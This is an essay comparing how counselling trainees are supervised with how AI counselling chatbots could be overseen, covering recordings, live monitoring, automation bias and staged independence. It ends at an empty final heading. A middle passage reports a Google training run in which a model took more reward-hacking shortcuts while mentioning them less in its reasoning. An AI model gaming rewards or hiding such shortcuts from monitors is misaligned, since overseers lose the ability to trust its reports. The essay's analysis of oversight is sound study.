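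Recordings do not seem to make supervisees more open about everything else. In *Effects of Competence Feedback on Psychotherapy Trainees' Self-Perceived Competence*, Weck, Junga and colleagues expected that constructive comments on a video would be a good experience for trainees, reduce their anxiety about being found out, and so make them more open. Over roughly ten months, trainees who received such comments became no more willing to disclose than trainees who did not. The questionnaire used to measure willingness to disclose was not very reliable in this sample, so the study could have missed a modest change.

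### How often supervisors look

Few supervisors in ordinary services seem to check the counsellor's account against the session itself. *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT* (Dorsey, Kerns and colleagues, 2018) analysed audio recordings of 438 supervision sessions in public mental health organisations in Washington State. The 28 supervisors had all trained in the treatment they were supervising, a form of CBT for children who have been through trauma. Supportive listening occurred in 99% of the sessions, asking for information in 97%, role-play by the clinician in 16% and review of progress notes in 6%. The supervisor reviewed actual practice in 5%, and even that figure includes looking at work a child had produced in therapy, as well as listening to or watching a session.

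In 64% of sessions, supervisors made some assessment of whether clinicians were following the treatment, but according to the coders this mostly consisted of informal questions. Those questions relied on clinicians' self-reports, which tend to overstate adherence.

Lack of time probably explains much of this. Supervisors spent an average of 12.4 minutes on each case, which is not enough to watch a session and then discuss it. Dorsey and colleagues compare their 5% with earlier self-report surveys, one of which found tape review in 13% of cases and another in nearly 20%. The surveys covered different services at different dates, so actual practice may have differed. Supervisors may also have overstated their use of recommended methods, much as therapists do.

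### How to score a recording

A supervisor can learn a lot from a video without scoring it, but a programme needs a scale to compare trainees or track their progress. One of the best known is the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Weck and colleagues used a German version with 14 items, including setting an agenda, pacing, dealing with objections, reviewing homework and choosing suitable strategies. A rater watches the session and scores each item from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent). The scale measures competence, so a therapist who sets homework in the last thirty seconds without explaining it should score badly for it, despite having used the technique.

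Two people watching the same video will not always agree. In that study, the intraclass correlation between raters was 0.74 for the first session of treatment and 0.71 for the seventeenth. Roughly speaking, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected differences between sessions, and the rest came from the raters. But those figures describe the average of two raters' scores, and averaging removes some of the noise. A standard formula gives the reliability of one rater working alone:

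reliability of one rater = reliability of the average of two ÷ (2 − reliability of the average of two)

For 0.74 this comes to 0.59, and for 0.71 to 0.55. Only a little over half of the variation in a single supervisor's scores would therefore reflect real differences between sessions, even if the supervisor had the training that raters in a trial receive. It would be unwise to fail a trainee, or approve one for independent work, based on one person's marks for one session. Competence also varies with how difficult the client is, which is a reason to sample several clients.

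Raters agree better about whether a technique was present than about how well the therapist used it. Project FACTS used a 1-to-7 scale for how extensively the therapist used each of 12 CBT techniques. In related work, *Linking organizational climate for evidence-based practice implementation to observed clinician behavior* reports agreement of 0.76 to 0.95 for the individual techniques. That took 11 specially trained coders, regular meetings to keep their standards consistent, and a second rating of nearly half the sessions.

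Raters trained on one kind of session may not score another kind reliably. Eisert, Kühne and colleagues (2025), in *Practice of therapeutic skills with memory versus video-based self-reflection*, trained their two raters on therapy in which both people sit in the same room. The pandemic then moved the sessions online, where the raters saw two faces in separate windows, without posture or most gestures. Agreement fell below 0.60, and the raters had to settle many of the scores by discussion. A typed conversation with a chatbot has no faces or voices either, and may last four minutes or continue intermittently for a week. A scale designed for hour-long sessions would need new reliability tests before clinicians or other AI systems used it to rate AI counselling.

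### Does reviewing recordings help?

The best evidence that feedback on recorded sessions improves therapists' skills comes from a German trial by Weck, Junga and colleagues (2021), *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome*. The 67 trainees in the trial were treating 114 patients with major depression, and all had ordinary supervision after every fourth session. Half, chosen at random, also received written feedback on videos of sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 of a 20-session course of CBT.

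Licensed psychotherapists gave the feedback, following the Cognitive Therapy Scale item by item. For each item, the trainee received a tick for a score above 4 and an exclamation mark for anything lower, and from the second report onwards a smiley for each point of improvement. The feedback also included specific written suggestions, such as cutting short a patient's complaints about her mother to leave time to discuss the homework properly.

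*Effect on competence.* Independent raters found that competence rose significantly more in the feedback group. Trainees' average rating of their own competence also rose with feedback, from 3.45 to 3.91, but barely changed without it, from 3.59 to 3.62. However, the feedback and the final assessment used the same 14-item scale. Trainees who have read several reports on whether they set an agenda will probably set one, so it is hard to tell how much they improved at therapy generally and how much they learned to score well on those items.

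Depression fell in both groups, with no evidence that it fell further in the feedback group, and the therapeutic alliance improved equally in both. Five detailed reports per patient, on top of normal supervision, therefore produced no benefit that a trial with 114 patients could detect. Because trainees in the comparison group already had regular supervision, this does not show that looking at sessions is useless to patients.

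Trainees also became better judges of themselves, and the video feedback may have helped, but the evidence for that is weak. At the start, their self-ratings had almost no correlation with the raters' scores (0.04), and by the end the correlation was 0.35. If the feedback made self-report more accurate, a supervisor could rely on self-report more later. The correlation was 0.33 among trainees who had the feedback and 0.23 among those who did not, but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

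#### Video against verbal report

The same research group also compared supervision based on video with supervision based on the supervisee's account, which is the comparison closest to the question a training clinic faces. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* (Kühne, Heinze and Weck, 2020) describes the design. Psychology students conducted 20-minute role-plays with people trained to act as depressed patients. Each student then had a 30-minute session with a supervisor. One group showed the supervisor the video, and the other described what had happened. According to Eisert and colleagues' summary of the result, which was published in 2024, the two groups did not differ significantly in competence afterwards.

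I would expect that in this design, because it took away most of what makes a verbal report unreliable.

The whole exchange took place within one appointment of three and a half hours, so students were describing a short conversation they had just had. They were taking part for course credit or a small payment, with a pretend patient, so they had little reason to hide a mistake. A trainee who saw the client six days ago and needs the supervisor's signature has had more time to forget and has more reason to hide mistakes. Kühne and colleagues cite an earlier trial with real therapy sessions, by Martino and colleagues, in which supervision based on recordings improved competence more than supervision based on verbal reports.

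Watching a video without feedback seems to achieve little. Eisert and colleagues had 34 psychology students practise for four weeks, writing reflections on their role-plays from either video or memory. Independent raters found no significant difference in how the two groups' skills developed. The students wrote mainly about what they had done well, and nobody pointed out what they had missed. A video is more useful when somebody with more experience comments on it, as in Weck's feedback trial. *Effects of adding video feedback to emotionally focused therapy supervision* (Wittenborn, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2022) also found some improvement in therapists' development when supervisors added video feedback, but it was a small proof-of-concept study.

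So finding out what happened in a session is a stronger reason to record it than training the counsellor. Most of these trials measured average skill or average symptoms, and none counted how many missed risk assessments supervisors found by reviewing recordings.

### Transcripts, summaries and an AI's account of itself

A supervisor who has a chatbot's saved transcript doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. But even a full transcript leaves out whatever the user chose not to type, and it may also leave out the developer's hidden instructions or details the system had stored from earlier conversations, either of which could explain a strange reply.

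But reading takes time, so a reviewer might have an AI system write a summary instead. Some tools that work alongside therapists already do this. If the reviewer reads only the summary, this is again close to Dana describing her week from memory. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking his lithium, and the chatbot congratulates him on listening to his body. A summary might read: "User discussed medication. Assistant offered validation and support." Every word is defensible, but the reviewer would move on without learning that the user had stopped his medication or that the chatbot had praised him for it.

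Therapists' reports were most accurate as general descriptions of a session and least accurate about particular techniques. A summary is also a general description, so it could be accurate overall and still omit an important sentence. If a separate system wrote the summary, the counselling model would not be describing its own work, although two similar models might overlook the same things. Project FACTS suggests a way to test the summaries. One group of clinicians could score a set of conversations from the summaries, and another group could score the same conversations from the transcripts. The difference between their scores would show how far the summaries mislead. Researchers should also count the statements about suicide, abuse or medication that the summaries left out.

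Reviewers may also want to know why a chatbot replied as it did. They can ask it, but the answer is new text written afterwards and may not describe what produced the original reply. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This looks more promising, since the reasoning comes first and a reviewer can compare it with the reply. But it is still the system's own account, and training can change that account without improving the behaviour.

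Google found an example of this in its own records, which it describes in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, known as reward hacks, are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

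The two percentages understate the change, because the number of shortcuts seems to have risen as well. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. If the 26% rise fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the same amount of work at the end would contain 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by counting suspicious words in its reasoning would therefore have thought its behaviour was improving.

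In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This resembles a trainee saying nothing about a botched risk assessment. In both cases the account goes to whoever gives the marks, and it becomes less informative when honesty lowers them. But a trainee who hides a mistake usually knows about it and fears the consequences, whereas Google's figures do not show that the model intended to conceal anything. Training makes whatever scores well more common, so penalising certain words can make them rarer without any decision to hide what they describe. The evidence also comes from one small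 run and one comparison, and neither was about counselling.

The remedies differ too. A supervisor can encourage disclosure by being less rigid and admitting to mistakes, but it isn't obvious that either would affect a model. A developer can leave the model's reasoning out of the scoring. This is harder with trainees, because their supervisors usually grade them too, though a clinic could assign supervision and grading to different people.

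This affects how a company should use an AI counsellor's reports on its own work. A chatbot might, for example, write a note after each conversation listing what it may have got wrong. If the company trains it to list fewer mistakes, the notes will probably get shorter whether or not the conversations improve. The company would do better to judge the system on the transcripts and leave the notes unscored. Reviewers could then open the transcript when a note contains an entry such as "did not ask whether he had the means at home", without taking an empty note as evidence that the conversation was safe.

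## What does watching a session live add, and can a person step in in time?

A supervisor watching a session live can usually get a message to the therapist within seconds of seeing a mistake. Trials have not shown that live supervision produces better therapists than reviewing the video later, and they did not measure whether stepping in prevented harm. The case for having a person watch AI counselling live therefore relies mostly on reasoning, plus a study of a medical chatbot in which the people watching never had to stop a conversation.

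### Getting a message into the room

Family therapists began using one-way mirrors in the 1950s. The supervisor sits in a darkened room behind the glass and sees the session without the client seeing her. At first she could only watch. Scherl and Haley (2000), in *Computer Monitor Supervision*, describe supervisors who could see a trainee making a simple error and had no way to say so until the interview ended. Supervisors have since tried several ways round this:

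- **Entering the room.** The supervisor walks in and helps, or takes over. This gives her the most control, but it also shows the client that the trainee is not in charge. She can instead knock and call the trainee out for a quick discussion, though the client will still realise that the therapist needed help.
- **Telephone.** The supervisor watches through the mirror and calls a phone in the therapy room, which often has a light instead of a bell. The trainee listens, hangs up and carries on. A typical message is that the trainee has been ignoring the father.
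- **Earpiece ("bug-in-the-ear").** The supervisor speaks and only the therapist hears. Because talking is so easy, some supervisors talk too much, and the therapist's eyes glaze over as she tries to listen to two people at once.
- **Bug-in-the-eye.** The supervisor's typed prompt stays on the screen, so the therapist can finish her sentence before she looks at it. With a webcam, the supervisor need not be in the building.

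When Dana changed the subject, the prompt "Ask about the brother" could have appeared on her screen while the client was still thinking about him.

Scherl and Haley tried the screen with six master's students over eight sessions. One student typed each message, the supervisor approved the wording, and a switch sent it to the therapist. An hour-long session had between six and 17 messages, or one every three and a half to ten minutes. Most were seven to nine words long, and the therapists acted on most of them within seconds.

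Some suggestions took so long to type that they arrived too late to be useful. One trainee received the prompt "Talk about something sensitive, like her mother", did not understand it, and had to leave the room to ask. In another session, a client could see the screen and later repeated several of the messages to his partner. Scherl had set up the screen himself and both men liked it, so their account is better evidence that prompts can arrive in time than of how often they do.

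Clients seem to tolerate being watched. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* lists a 2001 study of 108 clients who felt comfortable with live supervision. Those who found it helpful and unobtrusive were more satisfied with their therapy.

### Live prompts against later review

In *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016) compared live prompting with delayed video review. They randomly assigned 23 trainees to one or the other. The trainees treated 42 patients with cognitive behavioural therapy over 25 sessions.

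According to Goethe University's *Acceptance and Efficacy of Live Supervision*, the trial's registry entry, each trainee in the bug-in-the-eye group was to have eight live-supervised sessions and four video reviews while treating two patients, so a supervisor would have watched only about one therapy session in six live. The comparison group was to have 12 video reviews, in which trainee and supervisor spent 50 minutes on selected extracts.

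Two raters who did not know which group a trainee belonged to scored 195 videotapes. They found a stronger therapeutic alliance and greater competence in the live group, but both differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each therapist's first-session scores. With only 11 trainees in one group and 12 in the other, the better therapists could easily have ended up in the live group by chance, and Weck and colleagues warn that this might explain their result. The adjustment may also have hidden a real benefit, if supervisors were already sending prompts in that first session. Patients' outcomes did not differ between the groups.

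The patients did not seem to notice a difference either. *Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms* (Probst, Jakob and colleagues, 2018) analysed post-session questionnaires from patients and therapists in the same trial. Patients' ratings changed in much the same way in both groups. Therapists with live supervision reported a larger increase in how far sessions stirred up the patient's problems and the feelings attached to them. That was the only significant difference among several measures, so it may be due to chance.

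*Training substance abuse clinicians in motivational interviewing using live supervision via teleconferencing* (Smith, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger trial of live supervision at a distance. The researchers gave 97 drug treatment counsellors a two-day workshop, then randomly assigned 32 to live supervision, 32 to supervision based on tapes, and 33 to nothing further. Both supervised groups had five weekly sessions in which they interviewed actors playing patients. In the live method, the supervisor listens by telephone and coaches the counsellor through an earpiece (MedPath, *training motivational interviewing*).

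The researchers then rated the counsellors' sessions with real clients, which is a better test than asking them to interview another actor. Live supervision beat the workshop alone by about one standard deviation on the general spirit of the method and by 0.74 standard deviations on empathy. The comparison between live and tape supervision was mixed. Counsellors with live supervision gave more reflections (statements that restate the client's meaning) for each question they asked, while those with tape supervision used more complex reflections, which go beyond what the client said. Perhaps a prompt in the ear helps counsellors break a habit of asking too many questions, but they need time to think when learning a subtler skill. Smith and colleagues suggest combining the methods, but say that supervision has to become cheaper and less time-consuming before services can use it widely.

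The wider literature has the same pattern. Maaß, Kühne and colleagues (2022), in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*, found 138 publications, of which 87% were favourable to live supervision and more than half were not empirical. Only eight were randomised trials, with 339 participants between them. Live supervision did better than no supervision in 78% of the trials' comparisons, but better than delayed supervision in only 13%. The enthusiasm in the literature therefore has little trial evidence behind it. Live supervision may still have a modest advantage over delayed supervision, because this count ignores the size of each effect and small trials often miss real differences.

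These comparisons may understate the value of live supervision, because they mostly measure what the trainee has learned, and a prompt may do most of its good in the session where it appears. Maaß, Kühne and Ay-Bryson (2023) had 69 psychology students begin a therapy session with a simulated patient twice, and half had live supervision from a licensed therapist the second time. Observers rated the supervised students' skills at least 0.91 standard deviations higher. Because the supervisor was helping during the session being rated, the scores reflect what student and supervisor did together. That would be a weakness in a study of learning, but a client in danger benefits from a better session even if the trainee learns nothing from it.

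### Did stepping in prevent harm?

None of these trials measured that. Supervisors also had few chances to prevent anything serious, because the bug-in-the-eye trial excluded patients with suicidal tendencies, and both Smith's supervised sessions and Maaß's experiment used people acting as patients.

Experienced trainers believe that stepping in protects clients. Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek (2026), in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*, describe an Austrian programme in which trainees give one another therapy for their real problems, in front of about eight fellow students and two teaching therapists. The teachers can intervene directly to prevent a serious mistake. But an intervention can badly unsettle a trainee at a tense moment, they write, so the group should agree beforehand on when help is needed. Their account is based on their own experience and interviews with graduates,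 and they did not count mistakes.

Researchers could test whether live supervision protects clients without putting anyone at risk. An actor playing a client could tell each trainee, halfway through an otherwise ordinary session, that he has been collecting pills. The researchers would count how many trainees ask about intent and access, with and without a supervisor prompting them. Until somebody does this, the argument for live supervision is that a more experienced person sees the problem, can reach the therapist in seconds, and has the authority to take over. It is a good argument, but it applies to overseeing an AI system only if each of those things is true there too.

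### Where the person stands in an AI conversation

"Human in the loop" can refer to several arrangements that fail in different ways. A person may approve each message before the user sees it, watch the conversation with the power to stop it, or wait for a software alert.

Reviewing a message before it is sent gives the person the most control. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. AMIE interviewed the patient but was not allowed to give individual medical advice, and a second AI component checked each reply for such advice. AMIE then wrote a case note and a draft message. A physician could read the transcript, edit the draft and authorise it, or follow up with the patient directly. In 60 simulated cases,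 physicians and AMIE together made better decisions than physicians overseeing human clinicians who worked under the same restrictions.

This works because the questions in a medical consultation can go out unchecked while the diagnosis waits for a doctor. Counselling can't be divided this way, because asking questions and responding to answers are part of the help, so a clinician would have to approve every reply. If each approval took a minute, a conversation with 20 replies would include 20 minutes of waiting, and the clinician might as well have conducted it herself. Review before sending is more practical for things the user doesn't need immediately, such as a written plan for the week.

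When a person watches a session live and can stop it, the chatbot's replies reach the user without delay, but the watcher sees them no sooner than the user does. A supervisor may interrupt a therapist partway through an unwise remark, because it takes several seconds to say, but a chatbot's paragraph can appear all at once. The watcher therefore often cannot prevent the user from reading a harmful reply, so stepping in "in time" has to mean before the user acts on it. Even that requires someone to be watching live. Physicians must rate each reply from Mo, Alan Health's medical chatbot, within 15 minutes. That is fast for a clinic, but a user who has just typed that he is holding the pills could act sooner. In the Therabot trial, too, clinicians read messages only after the chatbot had sent them.

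With automatic handover, software monitors the conversation instead of a person. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching tool that clients of the American company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. A separate AI model assesses each message the client writes. If it detects a serious concern, such as active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who later decides whether to restore access.

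Software can respond at any hour and doesn't get bored. But when it pauses a conversation and notifies the therapist, the client still isn't in contact with a person. The therapist may be asleep or with another client, and the client has just lost the software he was talking to. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians confirmed the automated safeguards had escalated appropriately in a pilot with 299 adults. That is encouraging evidence about the alerts, but a person still has to respond to them, as Dana's supervisor did.

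### A hundred patients and no stops

The AMIE system has also talked to real patients, with a doctor watching every conversation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) ran the study at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025 and reported it in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE interviewed people by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The study covered medical history-taking rather than counselling, and it excluded people whose main complaint concerned mental health because earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.

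Each patient shared a computer screen over a video call with one of seven internal medicine physicians, who watched with camera and microphone off. The physicians had safety training and were to interrupt the chat for any of four reasons:

1. immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
2. significant emotional distress caused by the interaction with the AI
3. potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
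4. a request from the patient to stop

One hundred patients completed the conversation with AMIE, and the supervisors stopped none of the conversations. Three times, a supervisor spoke to the patient during the chat or at the end of it, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as still to come. The supervisor also spoke with every patient afterwards to clear up errors, so a count of stops leaves out much of what the supervisors did.

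No stops in 100 conversations is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. If a proportion *p* of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If 3% of a system's conversations were dangerous, it would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the result makes rates much above 3% unlikely. A system with a 1% rate would pass 37% of the time, and at 10,000 conversations a day it would have about 100 dangerous ones daily. The researchers also switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations because of delays, so each version was tested on only half the conversations.

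We can learn even less about counselling from this result, because the conversation closest to counselling is missing from the hundred. Of the 114 patients who began, two dropped out when it emerged during the chat that they met the exclusion criteria. One of them turned out to have a mental health concern, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit.

The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous reply, since there apparently were none. It does show that the doctors were present during the conversations, whereas reading afterwards was less dependable. In 16 of the 60 surveys that the patients' own clinicians returned, the clinician had not had a chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

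Watching live also had drawbacks. Patients could not take part on a phone, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Patients also knew that a doctor was present, which Brodeur and colleagues think may have changed their behaviour, for example by making them less likely to try to argue AMIE into a different answer. This could matter more in counselling. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who asked chatbots for emotional help had told nobody. If they knew a stranger was reading along, some might not mention the problems the stranger was there to notice.

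### Staying alert when little goes wrong

Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They described the chats as largely self-sustaining, so they mostly observed. This is a good sign for AMIE, but people are bad at watching for rare events.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in 1948, after wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals late in a watch. He sat people in front of a blank dial on which a pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. The task was easy, but over a two-hour session people missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

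Automation adds a different problem called automation bias, in which people who work with a usually reliable system tend to accept its output and stop checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those volunteers missed it more often than volunteers who had no aid. Unlike a tired watcher, who may not see a bad reply at all, a watcher with automation bias may read it carefully and assume there was a good reason for it.

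Scult and colleagues use the vigilance research to argue against having clinicians review every AI output, which they say may even reduce safety. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy, which runs its coaching tool without such review. The paper is right that having a reviewer doesn't guarantee safety. But Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps, and an inattentive reviewer is worse than none only if other people take fewer precautions because they rely on her. Reading a conversation about somebody's divorce is also more absorbing than watching a pointer, so researchers would have to measure how quickly clinicians' attention fades when they monitor AI counselling.

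A supervisor behind a mirror has several advantages over a person monitoring a reliable chatbot. She expects the trainee to need help, and she is usually right. Scherl and Haley's supervisors found something worth saying at least every ten minutes. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 500, and a clinician watches 20 conversations a day. She will see a dangerous reply about once every five weeks. By then she will have watched hundreds of harmless conversations and become used to not needing to concentrate.

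Coaching also keeps the supervisor busy. To write a useful prompt, she has to follow the client's story and compare what she would say next with what the trainee says. Mackworth found that telling watchers promptly about their hits and misses largely prevented the decline, and a live supervisor gets similar feedback when she sees whether each prompt worked. A monitor who can only stop the session may go for weeks without learning whether her judgement is any good. Supervisors' minds wander too, though, and no study has compared the two jobs directly.

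The AMIE study was unlikely to reveal the problem, because its seven supervisors watched an average of about 14 completed conversations each, spread over several months, and knew they were taking part in a safety study of something new. People a company employs to watch chats for eight hours a day will probably do worse.

The company could make the job more like coaching by asking the watcher to note what she would have said at certain points, before she sees the chatbot's reply. It could also mix in staged conversations that contain known errors and tell her straight away whether she caught them. She would then have errors to find more often than once in five weeks, and the company would learn what share of dangerous replies its watchers miss.

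## How does a trainee earn the right to work unobserved, and could an AI earn it the same way?

A trainee earns independence one task at a time, as supervisors who have watched her work decide that she needs less supervision. AI systems can go through similar stages, and Utah has allowed a few companies to try this, though for prescriptions rather than counselling. The main difficulty is that it takes thousands of cases without a dangerous error to show that such errors are rare, and those cases are evidence only about the version of the system that produced them.

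### Entrusting a task

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide which pieces of work they would trust a trainee to do alone. He called each one an entrustable professional activity, or EPA. An EPA describes a job to be done, whereas an ordinary competency describes the trainee. In the examples from *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents*, "manages a critically ill patient" is an EPA and "communicates respectfully with patients" is a competency.

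A job needs several competencies at once, so *Five Key Papers on Graduated Responsibility in Residency Education* recommends a grid showing which ones each activity requires. Dana might be warm, well organised and good at most of what a competency form covers, but still be unfit to run a first interview alone because she misses hints of danger.

The supervisor's decision is called entrustment, and it specifies how much supervision the trainee will have for that task. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the most common scale:

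1. The trainee watches but does not do the task.
2. The trainee does it with the supervisor present and guiding.
3. The trainee does it with the supervisor close by, ready to come if asked.
4. The supervisor is at a distance, or reviews the work afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

Counselling interns start high on this scale. Dana saw her clients alone and told her supervisor about them on Wednesday, which is level 4, and she had probably worked this way from her first week.

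*Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, from occupational therapy, shows what a full written EPA contains: a title, limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the competencies involved, the knowledge and experience required, the sources of evidence, the level expected at each stage of training, and an expiry date. An EPA for Dana might be "assess suicide risk in an adult outpatient", excluding clients who are intoxicated or psychotic. The evidence might be two role-plays, three recordings and one live observation, judged by different supervisors. She might reach level 3 halfway through the internship and lose it if she went a year without doing an assessment.

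Most entrustment is less formal than this. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a physician deciding whether to let a senior student take a history alone. The physician might agree if the patient is 29 and has a cough, but hesitate if he is 49 and also has chest pain. Supervisors often make these decisions without spelling them out, and they decide partly on the needs of the service, so a trainee may be working alone because nobody was free to watch her.

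*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes a form on which clinical teachers must first say whether they directly observed the student with patients. They then rate how much supervision the student should have at the next encounter. The first question guards against poor decisions made without direct observation, and it would be useful in counselling, where much of what supervisors know comes from the supervisee.

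### Levels of independence in psychology and counselling

Psychology programmes use the idea in a looser form. Fouad and colleagues' 2009 competency benchmarks describe what a trainee should be able to do before the practicum, before the internship, and before entering practice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which trains many psychologists, grades supervision by whether the supervisor is in the room, in the same area, or available by telephone. Trainee psychiatrists in Australia and New Zealand have formal EPAs, including some for psychotherapy.

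Counselling relies more on hours. California's 3,000-hour requirement ensures that a counsellor has had plenty of experience, but someone can repeat the same mistake throughout. The licence also ends required supervision for all of her work at once, so she can treat a kind of client she has never seen before, subject to a professional duty to stay within her competence. Under ten Cate's approach, she would earn independence separately for each kind of work.

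### How good are supervisors' judgements?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, so it may not carry over to counselling. Weller and colleagues (2014) analysed 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists. Scores were much more reliable when supervisors rated how independently the trainee could handle the case than in earlier studies that used the conventional scale. This makes sense, because supervising anaesthetists decide every day whether it is safe to leave a trainee alone, but rarely have to decide whether someone's work was a five or a six out of nine.

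A reliable rating can still be wrong. According to *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, entrustment correlates strongly with surgeons' performance in simulated operations. Earlier work outside surgery had linked entrustment to experience but had not assessed its relation to performance. That link could mean that more experienced people deserve more trust, or that supervisors trust whoever has been there longest. The second possibility would be a concern in counselling, since Schriger and colleagues found that therapists' reports of their own work became less accurate with experience. Doing well on a simulator also doesn't guarantee doing well with future patients.

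#### A trial of closer supervision

If supervisors loosen control too early, closer supervision should reduce errors. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn et al., 2018) tested this in a hospital. Twenty-two senior physicians each worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, they joined the junior doctors' daily rounds of patients already admitted. In the other, the usual practice, they stayed away from those rounds but were available if needed.

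The trial covered 1,259 patients. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with the usual kind. The 15% reduction was not statistically significant, so the results are compatible with a worthwhile reduction or with none. The trial also compared more supervision with less, so it provides little evidence about having no supervisor.

The effect on trainees was clearer. First-year doctors spoke for an average of 55 seconds per patient when the senior physician was there and 64 seconds when she was not. The share of junior doctors who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72% when she was present, but senior physicians rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the round. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* describes the same disagreement in surveys, where trainees tend to want less supervision than their seniors want to give.

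Medical educators worry that trainees who never decide anything will be less safe later, and *Doctors-in-training support strategy from incident report point of view* raises this concern about excessive supervision. It is a good reason to give Dana more independence before she is perfect, because in a year or two she will have to work without a supervisor. A chatbot does not become less competent because a clinician approves its messages, so the case for loosening its oversight has to rest instead on saving the clinician's time and getting help to users sooner.

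### Stages for AI

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade et al., 2024) proposes introducing AI into therapy in three stages, and compares them to the stages of automation in self-driving cars. Assistive AI does limited jobs for a therapist, such as drafting a session note. Collaborative AI suggests parts of the treatment, which the therapist checks and adapts. Autonomous AI conducts the therapy itself.

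This order is sensible for a clinic, but people who tell a general-purpose chatbot about their panic attacks are already using AI at the third stage. The stages also describe whole products, whereas entrustment would allow different levels for different tasks. The same system might send reminders about a sleep diary without any review, but need a clinician's approval for a safety plan. The proposal leaves open how much evidence a system needs before it moves up a stage.

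Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that regulates the profession concerned, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at first. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, applicants must describe the benchmarks for moving between phases and how they would go back a phase if results got worse. Companies can propose their own benchmarks, but they need the state's approval.

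#### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in which an AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

1. **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
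2. **Up to 500 patients.** The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. **After that.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a handover to a human.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases it must block or pass to a person. These include patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review everything.

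This is close to ten Cate's scheme because the task is narrow, someone directly checks the work, and each stage has a stated level of supervision. The state can also take the independence back.

A hundred patients are enough to detect a system that physicians often disagree with. If the true agreement rate were 90%, the AI would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But a high score doesn't prove that the prescriptions are right. The physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, so they may accept something they would not have chosen. A stricter test would have them prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two.

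#### When physicians disagree with each other

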